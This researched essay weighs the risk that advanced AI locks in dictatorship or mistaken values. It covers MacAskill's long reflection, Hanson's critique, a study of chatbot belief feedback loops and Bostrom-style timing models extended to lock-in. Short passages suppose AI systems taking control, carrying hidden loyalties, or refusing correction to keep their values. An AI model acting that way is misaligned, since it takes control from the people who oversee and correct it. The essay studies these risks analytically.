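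Governments have faster tools. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that the US defense secretary sanctioned Anthropic in 2026 under two laws on government supply chains. A federal court ruled in August that the Department of War's action was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The case shows that a government can quickly pressure a leading AI company, and that courts can still protect it. Neither side yet depends so heavily on the other that it has to avoid a fight.

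OpenAI operates under an October 2025 agreement with state attorneys general. But a critic quoted in Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement because the company's structure got in the way of a stock-market listing. A company that no longer needs investors or regulators may not keep the promises it made when it did.

These protections work best against a single company that tries to get far ahead of its competitors. They do much less to stop governments from becoming independent of taxpayers, which could happen even in a competitive market with strict antitrust law.

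### What if everyone got richer?

A monopoly might still be better than the present for many people. More than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and most of the world's population can't vote in free and fair elections. A poor farmer under a dictator has little political power to lose. If a monopoly paid her a good income and cured her children's illnesses, her life would improve.

She is also among the people least likely to get the money. The governments of the US and China would be best placed to tax the leading AI companies, and they would put their own citizens first. Hadshar points out that rich countries already give poor ones very little. Within a rich country, Hadshar expects some redistribution, but she told 80,000 Hours that handouts are less secure than wages because workers can strike. Oman's people did well because their ruler chose to spend the country's resource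 wealth on them, while people in Equatorial Guinea, which had similar wealth, had no way to make their ruler share it.

80,000 Hours lists other possible advantages. A company without rivals would not need to cut corners on safety, and a country without rivals would have nobody to fight a great war against. But the struggle to become that company or country could first make accidents and wars more likely.

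### Could it be undone?

Early on, a monopoly should be easier to undo than a dictatorship. A legislature could tax the company, force it to license its models, or take a stake in it. Herbst notes that the US government already owns stakes in about 40 companies, though he finds no obvious benefit to the public so far. But these measures require the government to be able to act against the company without crippling itself. If the army, the tax office and the hospitals all ran on one company's AI, officials would need a replacement ready before they could threaten to break up the company.

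Citizens could lose their power to resist at about the same time. Hadshar thinks AI may take over office work before manual work. Electricians and builders could then become more valuable for a while and use their bargaining power to demand public ownership or stronger democratic controls. Delaying all AI progress by ten years would postpone this period but not lengthen it. The period would last longer only if robots took longer to catch up with AI that does office work.

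## Could immature values become fixed with no dictator?

A country with free elections and competing AI companies can still do something terrible if nearly everyone there finds it acceptable. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that AI could make such a mistake permanent. People in the past were confident in moral views that now seem monstrous. We have probably made mistakes just as serious, and AI could fix them in place before we notice them.

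### If Rome had built AI

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that he often imagines second-century Romans developing the technologies we are developing now. Romans owned slaves and enjoyed watching people kill each other in the Colosseum, and hardly any of them thought women should have rights. Digital minds may one day be able to suffer, and people already own AI systems as property. Romans saw nothing wrong with owning people, so if their AI did exactly what they wanted, most of the beings in their future could be slaves, even if no emperor ordered it.

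Intelligence and effort do little to prevent such mistakes. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reprints an interview in which MacAskill points out that Aristotle thought hard about ethics and was ahead of his time on many issues, yet defended slavery because it allowed other people to live well.

We can't easily tell what our own worst mistakes are. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) lists what people with different moral views find most terrible about the present. Some point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, others to more than 70 million abortions a year or the destruction of nature. These people can't all be right, but hardly any of them approve of the world as it is.

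Democracies have corrected many injustices because the victims could protest, strike and eventually vote. Animals can't do this, and people slaughter more than 70 billion of them a year in factory farms. Digital minds might not either, because people could design them to enjoy serving and never complain. But giving digital minds full rights could also be a mistake, since they could multiply quickly, outvote humans and take control. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and AIs looks like.

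### Was the end of slavery an accident?

Slavery is also the most obvious counterexample, because people abolished it. If they would have done so anyway as they grew richer and better educated, we might outgrow our own mistakes too.

*Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) says that for most of the eighteenth century, Britons who thought about the slave trade at all saw it as unchangeable. In the late 1780s, a small group of activists in London began campaigning against it. Within a few years, petitions flooded Parliament and people across the country were boycotting slave-grown sugar. Britain abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833.

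The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Research in the 1970s disproved the first part by showing that the slave economy stayed profitable well into the nineteenth century. Christopher Brown, the historian whose work MacAskill relies on most, told 80,000 Hours that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who abandoned slavery because it had become unprofitable. He considers abolition to have been "very unlikely", though he accepts that nobody can prove this.

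Brown thinks Britain's loss of its American colonies created an unusual opportunity for abolitionists. The American Revolution had made liberty and slavery political topics, and Britons were asking what their empire was for. Many already sensed that slavery was wrong, but that had never been enough to make them act. Now the cause was also useful to influential people, such as Evangelicals who wanted to make piety fashionable. The Netherlands was also rich and commercial, but MacAskill notes that antislavery petitions there got almost no signatures. He suggests that a world with today's technology might have had only about an even chance of abolishing slavery.

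Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Brown, put to him the opposing case that slavery might have become intolerable sooner or later, because people tend to care more about harm and fairness as countries become richer and better educated. Brown replied that the wealthiest nations in eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. He also thinks the antislavery movement helped to cause the change in values, since the campaign for women's rights grew directly out of it. However, he finds one version of the economic argument more plausible, in which growth gave political influence to people who were too poor to own slaves and resented those who did. He says historians haven't settled how abolition and the Industrial Revolution were related.

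Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) objects that MacAskill credits moral change with ending slavery, when revolution, war and payments to slaveowners ended it. His book doesn't mention Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti, or Abraham Lincoln. If force played a large part in ending slavery, AI is even more worrying. Enslaved people in Haiti could defeat their masters, but digital minds or human victims might have no chance against a society defended by loyal machines.

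If abolition was as accidental as Brown argues, there is more reason to fear lock-in but less reason to expect that delaying AI by ten years would improve the values people lock in. Suppose a society has a 20 percent chance in each decade of correcting a particular moral mistake. Its chance of correcting the mistake is 20 percent during a ten-year delay and 89 percent over a century. If the chance is only 2 percent per decade, a ten-year delay achieves very little, and even a century gives it only an 18 percent chance.

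### A rich, free world that falls short

In *Better Futures*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended and animals hardly suffer. They think even this world could lose most of the value the future might have had.

One reason is that if more happy lives make the world better, a civilization that fills a galaxy could be billions of times more valuable than one that stays in the solar system. Another is uncertainty about what makes a life go well. If only pleasure matters, a world of artists and scholars wastes resources that could have supported far more bliss, but if friendship and knowledge matter too, a world of blissful minds without them is a terrible loss. The people living in these worlds might never notice anything wrong.

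Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this by treating the value of the future as a product of several independent factors, each between 0 and 1:

*V* = *x*<sub>1</sub> × *x*<sub>2</sub> × … × *x*<sub>*N*</sub>

If each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the expected value of the future is 1/2<sup>*N*</sup>, or about 3 percent with five factors. A world that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth is worth 0.1, even though its average score is 0.82.

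This result depends on multiplying the factors. If we averaged them, the same world would be worth 0.82. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplication by pointing out that severe depression can ruin a life that is otherwise going very well. That seems right, but it is less obvious that a happy, free civilization is nearly worthless because it could have been larger.

Their definition of value also has a consequence that many people would reject. If a coin flip between extinction and the best future we could realistically achieve is better than a lesser future for certain, then the lesser future is worth less than half as much as the best one. They conclude that we should hope for a 60 percent chance of a near-perfect future and a 40 percent chance of extinction over many futures that seem wonderful. They stress that it might still be wrong to choose that gamble, and admit that their view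 isn't intuitively obvious. Anyone who would rather have the common-sense utopia for certain has good reason to think the target is wider than they say.

MacAskill has become somewhat more optimistic. In *What We Owe the Future*, he estimated that, if humanity survives, the future will on average be less than 1 percent as good as it could be. His estimate in *Better Futures* is 5 to 10 percent. On the person-affecting view, though, much of the shortfall wouldn't count, because it consists of the lives of people who will never exist.

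### Would free people find the right answers?

Even if a good future is a narrow target, people could reach it by aiming well. Moral realists believe there are facts about what is good that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and some of them expect free people with enough time and intelligence to discover those facts. MacAskill began with this argument when he offered the strongest arguments against his own view in his 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours. He suggested that since we expect people in 10,000 years to have excellent chemistry, perhaps they will have excellent ethics too. Some readers of drafts of *Better Futures* thought that even a world dictator would probably work out what was right and do it.

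Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't persuaded, because knowing what is right may not make people do it. Many people believe they should give more to charity but don't. If moral beliefs always motivated people, some would avoid learning anything that might require a sacrifice. Superintelligent advisers might not change this, since politicians usually choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to put it into practice. MacAskill knows of no leader who took power and then hired philosophers to challenge his ideology.

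If there are no moral facts, agreement seems even less likely. Two people might both conclude that only happiness matters and still disagree about which of countless possible experiences is the happiest. More reflection could drive them further apart, like two walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions.

But a good future doesn't require everyone to agree. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a compromise like this is the most likely way to reach a mostly great future. It would work only if the minority had some bargaining power. So a free world that is wrong about many things could still turn out far better than a dictatorship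 with the same mistaken views.

### A long reflection

MacAskill's remedy is a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. In *What We Owe the Future*, he writes that if lock-in is going to happen, open-minded and exploratory values are better than narrow ones, but that removing the risk altogether would be better still (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023).

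Estimates of how long the reflection would take vary enormously. MacAskill suggests 10,000 years in one of the interviews MichaelA collected and a million in another. The estimate in a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute is perhaps tens of thousands of years. Ord has suggested centuries or more. In 2022, MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that it could all take about a decade if AI sped up ethical thinking as much as it might speed up science.

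Even the longer periods would be short compared with the future they are meant to improve. If civilization lasted a billion years, 10,000 years would be the same fraction of that time as seven hours are of an 80-year life.

A long reflection would postpone space settlement and other permanent commitments, but sick people wouldn't have to wait for cures. MacAskill's plan assumes that advanced AI already exists, and he says that humanity might deal with problems such as poverty during the reflection. A person could therefore consistently want both general AI soon and a long reflection afterward. But early AI might make restraint impossible. To hold back, a country that could claim thousands of star systems would have to trust its rivals not to claim them first.

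MacAskill says it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it. He would prefer AI to supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of experience, while people make the judgments. People might hand some decisions over to AI gradually, over a very long time.

Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, has a different doubt about plans that rely on careful and open-minded people controlling the future. If such people are in control, they will already have avoided most of the worst outcomes, and the plans do little about futures in which somebody else is in charge.

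### Is holding back change more dangerous?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that a long reflection could cause the lock-in it is supposed to prevent. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) calls the proposal "spectacularly bad". *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* excerpts his argument that many small choices add up within decades to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. The spread of cars, for example, reshaped cities without anyone deciding that it should. Hanson thinks that preventing all such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive global control than preventing a nuclear war.

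In the Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson reviews MacAskill's book and distinguishes two ways values could stop changing. A single power could impose its own, or competition could gradually spread whichever values best help their holders multiply and win. MacAskill wants to guard against both, and suggests international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous. Hanson thinks competition might eventually make everyone's values alike, but that a central power able to restrict competition would do so much faster.

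Hanson also doubts that AI would keep its values just because it never dies. Companies and cities can outlive people by centuries, and their values often change. That comparison is weak, because a company can't restore an exact copy of its founders, as an AI could. But this weakness doesn't affect his objection to central control, which is that any authority strong enough to keep the world's options open for a thousand years could also close them.

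MacAskill recognizes part of this problem, which he calls the "lock-in paradox". People may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in of values. *Long reflection*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a related criticism. People would have to make irreversible decisions about global government and human enhancement to make the world safe enough for reflection, but these are among the decisions they were supposed to reflect on first.

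Leaving everything to competition would also reward values that help people win, even if those values are bad. A culture that had many children and built a large army could spread across the world while treating digital minds terribly. Hanson replies that deliberation by experts hasn't changed values much in the past, so there is little reason to rely on it.

Other critics worry that waiting would make people worse at moral thinking. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that people who deceive themselves suffer for it in war, trade and engineering. In a world that held back growth, the main way to get richer would be to take from others, and people would use moral arguments to justify it. Ideas might then spread because they were fun to believe or made opponents look bad. The essay admits that MacAskill doesn't clearly call for an end to growth, and a long reflection that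 allowed growth would avoid much of the problem.

A commenter on the essay argues that people often become devoted altruists because they are desperate about the state of the world, so fewer people might care enough about ethics to do the work once every emergency had been dealt with.

Values don't necessarily improve with time. *Better Futures* points out that factory farming didn't exist in 1900 and that imprisonment rates have risen hugely. It also warns that we can easily overestimate progress, because we judge the past by the values that happened to win. If Germany had won the Second World War, people today might be just as sure that morality had advanced.

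### Do chatbots narrow what people believe?

Values could also become fixed without anyone deciding that they should. A chatbot learns from what people write, influences what they think, and then learns from what they write next. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that this loop could lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs.

In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes a series of imperfect measurements and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs, giving each person's a weight of λ<sub>1</sub>, and reports the result to everyone. People give the AI's answer a weight of λ<sub>2</sub>. A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own.

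The trouble is that people treat the AI's answer as new evidence when it partly repeats what they told it. Each time their old beliefs pass through the AI and back, the confidence attached to them is multiplied by

(*N* − 1) × λ<sub>1</sub> × λ<sub>2</sub>.

If this number is 1 or less, new measurements eventually correct the early errors and everyone finds the right answer. If it is more than 1, confidence in the old beliefs grows exponentially, too fast for new measurements to correct them, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer.

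With 100 people, this happens if both weights are just above 0.1. If both were 0.2, confidence would quadruple on every round trip. An AI that learned from only one person would be much less dangerous, because the product of the two weights would have to exceed 1. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each opinion less when it comes from a larger group, so a chatbot with a hundred million users doesn't automatically pass the threshold.

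The model makes the strong assumptions that the AI knows only what people tell it, that people never talk to each other, and that nobody realizes they are hearing their own opinions repeated. Real AI systems can get information from elsewhere, and people can check facts. The unknown number in the model also has a correct value that measurements can reveal, but there is no comparable way to find the correct answers to moral questions, if they exist.

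Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people. They debated four topics from a Reddit forum, including whether a falling population is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an authority that could see everyone's beliefs. The group ended up close to one extreme on every topic. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language as well as in equations. The simulations are weak evidence about people, because the same model played every part, including the authority, and the researchers told it how much to trust the authority.

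Their best evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 people and older versions of ChatGPT over about a year. The researchers extracted the concepts people mentioned and measured how varied they were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. These concepts became less varied over time in messages to GPT-4 but more varied in messages to GPT-3.5. After each of the three model updates they could study, the trend turned downward.

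An update might also have attracted different users, so the researchers followed the most active 1 percent individually. All six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant, and neither was for the main measure. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

The data also can't show whether people came to agree with each other. Two users on opposite sides of the abortion debate mention many of the same concepts. If half the users stopped discussing religion, variety could fall even if nobody changed their mind.

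Laboratory experiments cited by Qiu and colleagues find that AI can reduce the range of people's opinions and amplify their biases, but these experiments are mostly short and artificial. Researchers have studied social media for much longer, and reviews of that work still haven't settled whether recommendation algorithms trap people in echo chambers. A better test, which AI companies are in the best position to run, would randomly give people different versions of a chatbot and follow their opinions for months.

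### Values that developers write down

Developers also choose values for their models deliberately. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe in ordinary language how each company's models should behave. In one training method, a model judges which of two answers better fits a set of written principles, and developers then train it to prefer answers like the better one. Both companies have revised their documents since first publishing them.

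If a model's values come from a written document rather than from its users, outsiders can read the document and object to it, and the developer can correct a mistake for every user at once. But a mistake that nobody recognizes also reaches every user. If a few companies' models taught most of the world's children, and those companies' documents all took the same view of digital minds, that view could become very hard to question even though no law protected it.

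Criticism can correct an AI's values only if it comes from outside the AI's influence. Qiu and colleagues note that current training methods treat human feedback as something that AI can't influence. If users had relied on a model for ten years and the company then asked them whether its values were right, their approval might partly reflect what they had learned from the model.

Preventing misuse also conflicts with keeping values open to change. *Better Futures* recommends that advanced AI accept correction and also have good, reflective values of its own. An AI that accepted any correction could become a dictator's tool. An AI that refused to give up its values could resist the dictator, but it might also resist a later generation that had found a serious mistake in those values.

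## How likely and how bad must lock-in be to outweigh the gains?

Whether lock-in justifies delaying general AI depends on how likely it is, how bad life under it would be, and how quickly the risk would fall during the delay. Bostrom's mathematical model of such choices counts only the interests of people alive today. In his model, the catastrophe is superintelligence killing everyone, but a small change makes the model apply to a permanent dictatorship.

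### Now or never

In the simplest version, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never builds it. People alive today will live another 40 years on average without it, or another 1,400 with it if the launch doesn't kill everyone at once. If *x* is the chance that it does, launching gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97 percent.

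The threshold is so high because 1,400 years is 35 times as long as 40, so any chance above 1 in 35 of living that long increases life expectancy. The threshold would be much lower if the medicine were less effective. If AI added only 20 years, for a total of 60, launching would increase life expectancy only if the risk was below 33 percent.

When a reader objected to the 97 percent figure, Bostrom replied that the model doesn't show that such a risk is acceptable, only that life expectancy would go up. He told another reader that he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily. Few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double the time they have left, and his later models account for this. In one, doubling the length of a life makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable. Applying that assumption to the simple model lowers the threshold from 97 to 93 percent.

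### Replacing death with dictatorship

The following extension is an illustration and isn't in Bostrom's paper. Suppose that AI does what its controllers want, so the danger is lock-in instead of death. Let *V* be the value of an average person's remaining life if the launch goes well, *S* its value without superintelligence, and *L* its value under lock-in. Measured in years of ordinary life today, *V* = 1,400 and *S* = 40. *L* is negative if people under the regime would be better off dead.

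Launching now is better than never building superintelligence if (1 − *x*)*V* + *xL* is more than *S*, where *x* is now the chance of lock-in. That is true when

*x* < (*V* − *S*) / (*V* − *L*).

| Value of life under lock-in (*L*) | Launching beats never building it if the chance of lock-in is below |
|---|---|
| 0, the same as immediate death | 97% |
| −1,400, as bad as the good outcome is good | 49% |
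| −14,000, ten times as bad as that | 9% |

If *L* is above 40, launching is better no matter how likely lock-in is, because even the people living under the regime are better off than they would have been without AI.

Nonplus estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, a figure between the last two thresholds. At that probability, launching is better unless *L* is below about −4,500. An *L* that low would mean 1,400 years of life, each more than three times as bad as an ordinary year is good.

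*L* is an average over all the regimes that might arise, so a few terrible ones can lower it a lot. Suppose that life under most dictators would be half as good as after a successful launch, which gives a value of 700, but that the value under a cruel minority of them would be −14,000. If one regime in ten were cruel, *L* would be −770 and the threshold would be 63 percent. *L* would fall below −4,500 only if more than about a third of the regimes were cruel.

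These results also depend on how much AI extends life. If it added only 20 years, a lock-in as bad as the good outcome is good would have an *L* of −60, and the threshold would be 17 percent, so a 23 percent risk would be too high. People who doubt that AI can stop aging therefore have much more reason to worry about dictatorship than people who expect to live for centuries.

### How long is it worth waiting?

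In Bostrom's second model, people can also choose when to launch. The chance of catastrophe is *p* if they launch today, and it falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. The symbol *r* is the rate of that fall in continuous form, so a fall of 10 percent a year gives *r* = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. Until the launch, each person's yearly risk of death is *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40. After a successful launch it is *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400. If the launch happens in *t* years, the average person can expect to live

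*E*(*t*) = (1 − e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>) / *m*<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup> × (1 − *p*e<sup>−*rt*</sup>) / *m*<sub>1</sub>

more years. The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive by then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest when

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)].

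If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

This applies to lock-in if we multiply *p* by *k* = 1 − *L*/*V*, because a launch with a chance *p* of lock-in is worth (1 − *p*)*V* + *pL*, which equals *V*(1 − *kp*). The value of *k* is 1 if lock-in is as bad as death, 2 if it is as bad as the good outcome is good, and 0.5 if it is half as good as the good outcome. The table gives the best number of years to wait if the chance of lock-in starts at 23 percent.

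| Yearly fall in the risk | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 11 (*L* = −14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 7.2 | 40 |
| 10% | 0 | 2.0 | 8.6 | 25 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 15 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 6.2 |

If the risk of lock-in falls by only 2 percent a year, waiting isn't worthwhile unless lock-in is extremely bad. Suppose lock-in is as bad as death and the risk starts at 23 percent. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the first year of waiting lowers it by 2.3 percentage points. About 2.5 percent of people die during that year. They lose only a 77 percent chance of a good outcome, because the launch might have led to lock-in anyway, so their deaths are equivalent to a loss of about 1.9 points. This is less than the gain, so the first year is worth waiting. By the third year, the gain has shrunk to about 1.9 points and the loss has risen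 to 2.0, so it is better to launch. If the risk fell by only 2 percent a year, the first year of waiting would lower it by less than half a point, and the loss would still be 1.9 points.

Faster improvement doesn't always justify a longer wait. When *k* is 2, the wait in the table is longest if the risk falls by 10 percent a year. If the risk halves every year, most of it is gone in less than four years, and there is little reason to wait longer.

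The last column is different because an immediate launch would, on average, be worse for people than death. If the risk fell by 2 percent a year, the best wait would be 77 years, and only about 15 percent of the people alive today would live to see the launch.

Elsewhere in the table, the optimal launch date comes while the risk is still high. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year and *k* is 2, the model's optimal launch comes when there is still a 9 percent chance of a regime as bad as the good outcome is good. Waiting longer would lose more from ordinary deaths than it would gain in safety.

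### How much do the assumptions matter?

The short waits depend heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI medicine added only 20 years and the risk fell by 10 percent a year, the best wait for a lock-in as bad as death would be 12 years instead of two. If the risk fell by only 2 percent a year, the best wait would still be 11 years. Longer waits are justified in these cases because people who die during the delay miss far fewer years of life.

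Impatience can lengthen or shorten the best wait before launch. Bostrom considers people who value each future year 3 percent less than the year before. They care less about the distant centuries that a successful launch would give them, so they are willing to wait longer. The best wait rises from 2 to 4 years when *k* is 1, and from 8.6 to 10.5 years when *k* is 2. But if life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, they want it to start sooner. The best wait then drops to zero when *k* is 1 and to about 6 years when *k* is 2.

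The least realistic assumption is that the risk falls steadily each year, and Bostrom replaces it in a later model. He expects researchers to make moderate progress in reducing the risk until AGI exists, very rapid progress for some weeks or months once they can test the finished system, and fast progress for about another year. Progress then slows because researchers have solved the easiest problems. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely.

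That advice may not apply to lock-in. During such a pause, a company or government would have a finished AGI that the public couldn't use. Sole access to the strongest AI is one way a small group could seize power, so the pause itself could be dangerous. More months of testing might show that the AI obeys its owners, but wouldn't make the owners more trustworthy. Outside inspectors could use the time to look for hidden loyalties in the AI, but only if the owners gave them access.

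It is also unclear whether the risk of lock-in would fall by 10 percent a year, by 2 percent, or at all. A country gets few chances to test whether its courts can stop a president who commands a robot army, whereas engineers can test an AI system thousands of times.

### What would life under lock-in be like?

The value of *L* depends on how long people would live under the regime and how good each year would be. Billions of people already live without free elections, and most of them presumably think their lives are worth living. So ordinary authoritarian rule probably wouldn't make *L* negative.

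If the ruler shared the new medicine, *L* could be high even under a fairly unpleasant regime. If each year were only a tenth as good as an ordinary one, 1,400 of them would still be worth 140 ordinary years, more than the 40 that people can expect without AI. The regime would be worse than having no superintelligence only if each year under it were worth less than 1/35 of an ordinary one.

If the ruler kept the medicine from people, they would live about 40 more years, and *L* would be between 0 and 40 as long as life was bearable. In the timing model, *k* would then be very close to 1. For people alive today, a dictator who withheld the cures would be almost as bad as a launch that killed everyone, because they would miss the extra centuries either way.

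The worst cases, with values of *L* like −1,400, require a cruel regime that also extends the lives of people who can't escape it. If people were as miserable as they are now happy, but still died after 40 years, *L* would be only −40 and the threshold in the simple model would be 94 percent.

Past dictatorships give only a rough idea of which of these outcomes is most likely, because people's health has differed so much between autocracies such as Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Even the better examples may be too encouraging, since a ruler with general AI wouldn't need healthy workers and soldiers.

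But sharing would be cheaper than ever. Once AI has found a drug, each dose may cost little to make, and robots could run the clinics. One commenter on the LessWrong version of Bostrom's paper argues that the economic reason for forcing people to work disappears when machines do everything better. If the powerful are mostly selfish but not sadistic, the commenter expects them to help the poor when it costs them almost nothing.

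Another commenter, cousin_it, replies that powerful people want to feel superior as well as rich, and that this has often had ugly results. He thinks Bostrom neglects the possibility that many people end up in "inescapable servitude". A third commenter points to how people treat animals, over which they have almost total power. The animal example is some evidence because it involves real behavior. But most people don't see farm animals as equals, whereas a ruler might have friends and relatives among the people he ruled.

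A ruler might also share the medicine to control people. If staying young required a treatment every year, the government could refuse it to anyone who joined a protest. Protesters would risk losing centuries of life instead of decades, so few would dare. *L* could be well above 40 under such a regime, but the treatment that raised it would also help keep the ruler in power.

Limited access could remove most of the benefit even without any cruelty. A commenter imagines that only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires get to live 1,400 years. That would raise the average remaining life of everyone alive today by about four hours.

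### Is freedom worth more than years?

A count of life-years leaves out freedom unless someone decides how much less an unfree year is worth. A woman who values a year without political rights half as much as a free one would still choose 1,400 unfree years over 40 free ones. To choose the 40, she would have to value an unfree year at less than a thirty-fifth of a free one.

Some people seem to value freedom that highly, since they have risked their lives for it. But they often did so for their children or their country, and a model based only on each person's own wellbeing leaves that out. It also leaves out the injustice of ruling people without their consent if they are comfortable.

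The problem is worse if rulers can change what people want. In the same LessWrong discussion, a commenter imagines the head of an AI company as "God-Emperor" of a rich world whose people live forever and have been brainwashed into gratitude. The commenter thinks this would be less than ideal but arguably far better than a world with death and suffering. If *L* measures only how people feel, the commenter is right, and *L* could be as high as *V*. Many people would still find such a world horrifying. More evidence about wellbeing wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether contentment is what matters.

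### Counting future generations

On the impersonal view, the welfare of people alive today is a tiny part of the total value at stake. Bostrom's 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that the galaxies around ours contain about 10 trillion stars, and that each star could support about 10 billion people. By that estimate, more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling those galaxies.

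Bostrom still concluded that safety matters more than speed. In a billion-year future, a one-year delay loses only about a billionth of its value, so reducing the chance of losing everything by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years.

Lock-in might destroy only part of the future's value, so the calculation needs one more factor:

longest worthwhile delay = reduction in risk × share of value destroyed × length of the lock-in.

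A permanent lock-in that destroyed half the value of a billion-year future would justify a delay of up to 5 million years for each percentage point of risk avoided. If it destroyed 1 percent of the value, the figure would be 100,000 years. A ten-year delay that reduced the risk by one percentage point would be worthwhile even if lock-in destroyed only a millionth of the future's value.

The impersonal argument for delay depends almost entirely on lock-in being permanent. If a dictatorship destroyed everything of value for a thousand years and then collapsed, preventing it would justify only ten years of delay for each percentage point of risk removed, or five years if it destroyed half the value. Anyone who doubts that AI can make a regime last for millions of years should find the argument much less persuasive.

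The share destroyed also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a free world would usually waste most of its potential too, as MacAskill expects, a dictatorship would destroy less than it seems to.

### Other disasters while waiting

The 10-million-year figure also holds only if nothing else goes wrong during the delay. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers posed a 0.1 percent risk of human extinction each year until superintelligence could protect against them, a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point of extinction risk. To offset that risk, the delay would have to reduce by about two percentage points the chance of a lock-in that destroyed half the future's value.

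The timing formula can include this. An illustrative version replaces the yearly death rate *m*<sub>0</sub> with the 0.1 percent chance of extinction, sets *m*<sub>1</sub> to zero, and replaces *k* with the share of value that lock-in destroys. With the same 23 percent starting chance of lock-in, the best waits are much longer than before.

| Share of future value destroyed | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 2% a year |
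|---|---|---|
| All | 30 years | 78 years |
| Half | 24 years | 44 years |
| A tenth | 8 years | 0 |

If the risk falls by 2 percent a year, someone who cares only about people alive today and thinks lock-in is as bad as death should want to launch immediately. Someone who counts all future lives equally, and thinks lock-in would destroy half their value, should want to wait 44 years.

### Does the impersonal argument apply to lock-in?

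The argument in *Astronomical Waste* applies best to risks like an asteroid strike, which might leave no civilization at all if it killed everyone. Some critics of the case for delay object that after an AI takeover, AIs could build their own civilization, and their lives might be as valuable as ours. A utilitarian who doesn't favor humans over other minds would then need evidence that this civilization would be worse than a human one, and these critics think advocates of delay rarely provide any.

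The same objection applies to lock-in, which would leave even more behind. A dictator's descendants might settle the galaxy and fill it with happy people. Anyone using the impersonal argument against lock-in therefore has to show that the regime would make the future worse overall, not only unjust.

However, the loss from lock-in doesn't have to be large to outweigh the gains. A millionth of a billion-year future is worth a thousand years, so a permanent dictatorship would only need to be slightly worse on average than the alternative. There is some reason to expect that it would be, because a dictator's mistakes would be harder to correct than a free society's. The objection is stronger against people who are sure that lock-in would destroy almost everything.

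A commenter on Bostrom's 2026 paper objects to the size of the numbers. If trillions of trillions of possible people each count as much as a living person, everyone alive today counts for almost nothing by comparison, and the commenter calls this a "ghastly moral stance". People who share that reaction could limit the weight they give future lives, but that would also shrink the 10 million years.

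### Between the two views

Most people care somewhat about future generations, though less about each possible person than about their own children. A reader reran Bostrom's timing model to see how much difference this would make. With a 20 percent chance of catastrophe that fell by 10 percent a year, purely self-interested people should wait eight months, which would give them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect to live 1,008 years. The reader admits that the method is crude, but it shows that modest concern for the future can justify a much longer wait.

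Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, makes a stronger criticism. He argues that if earlier generations had reasoned like this, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He adds that people alive now care about the future of humanity, so a model of their interests should include it.

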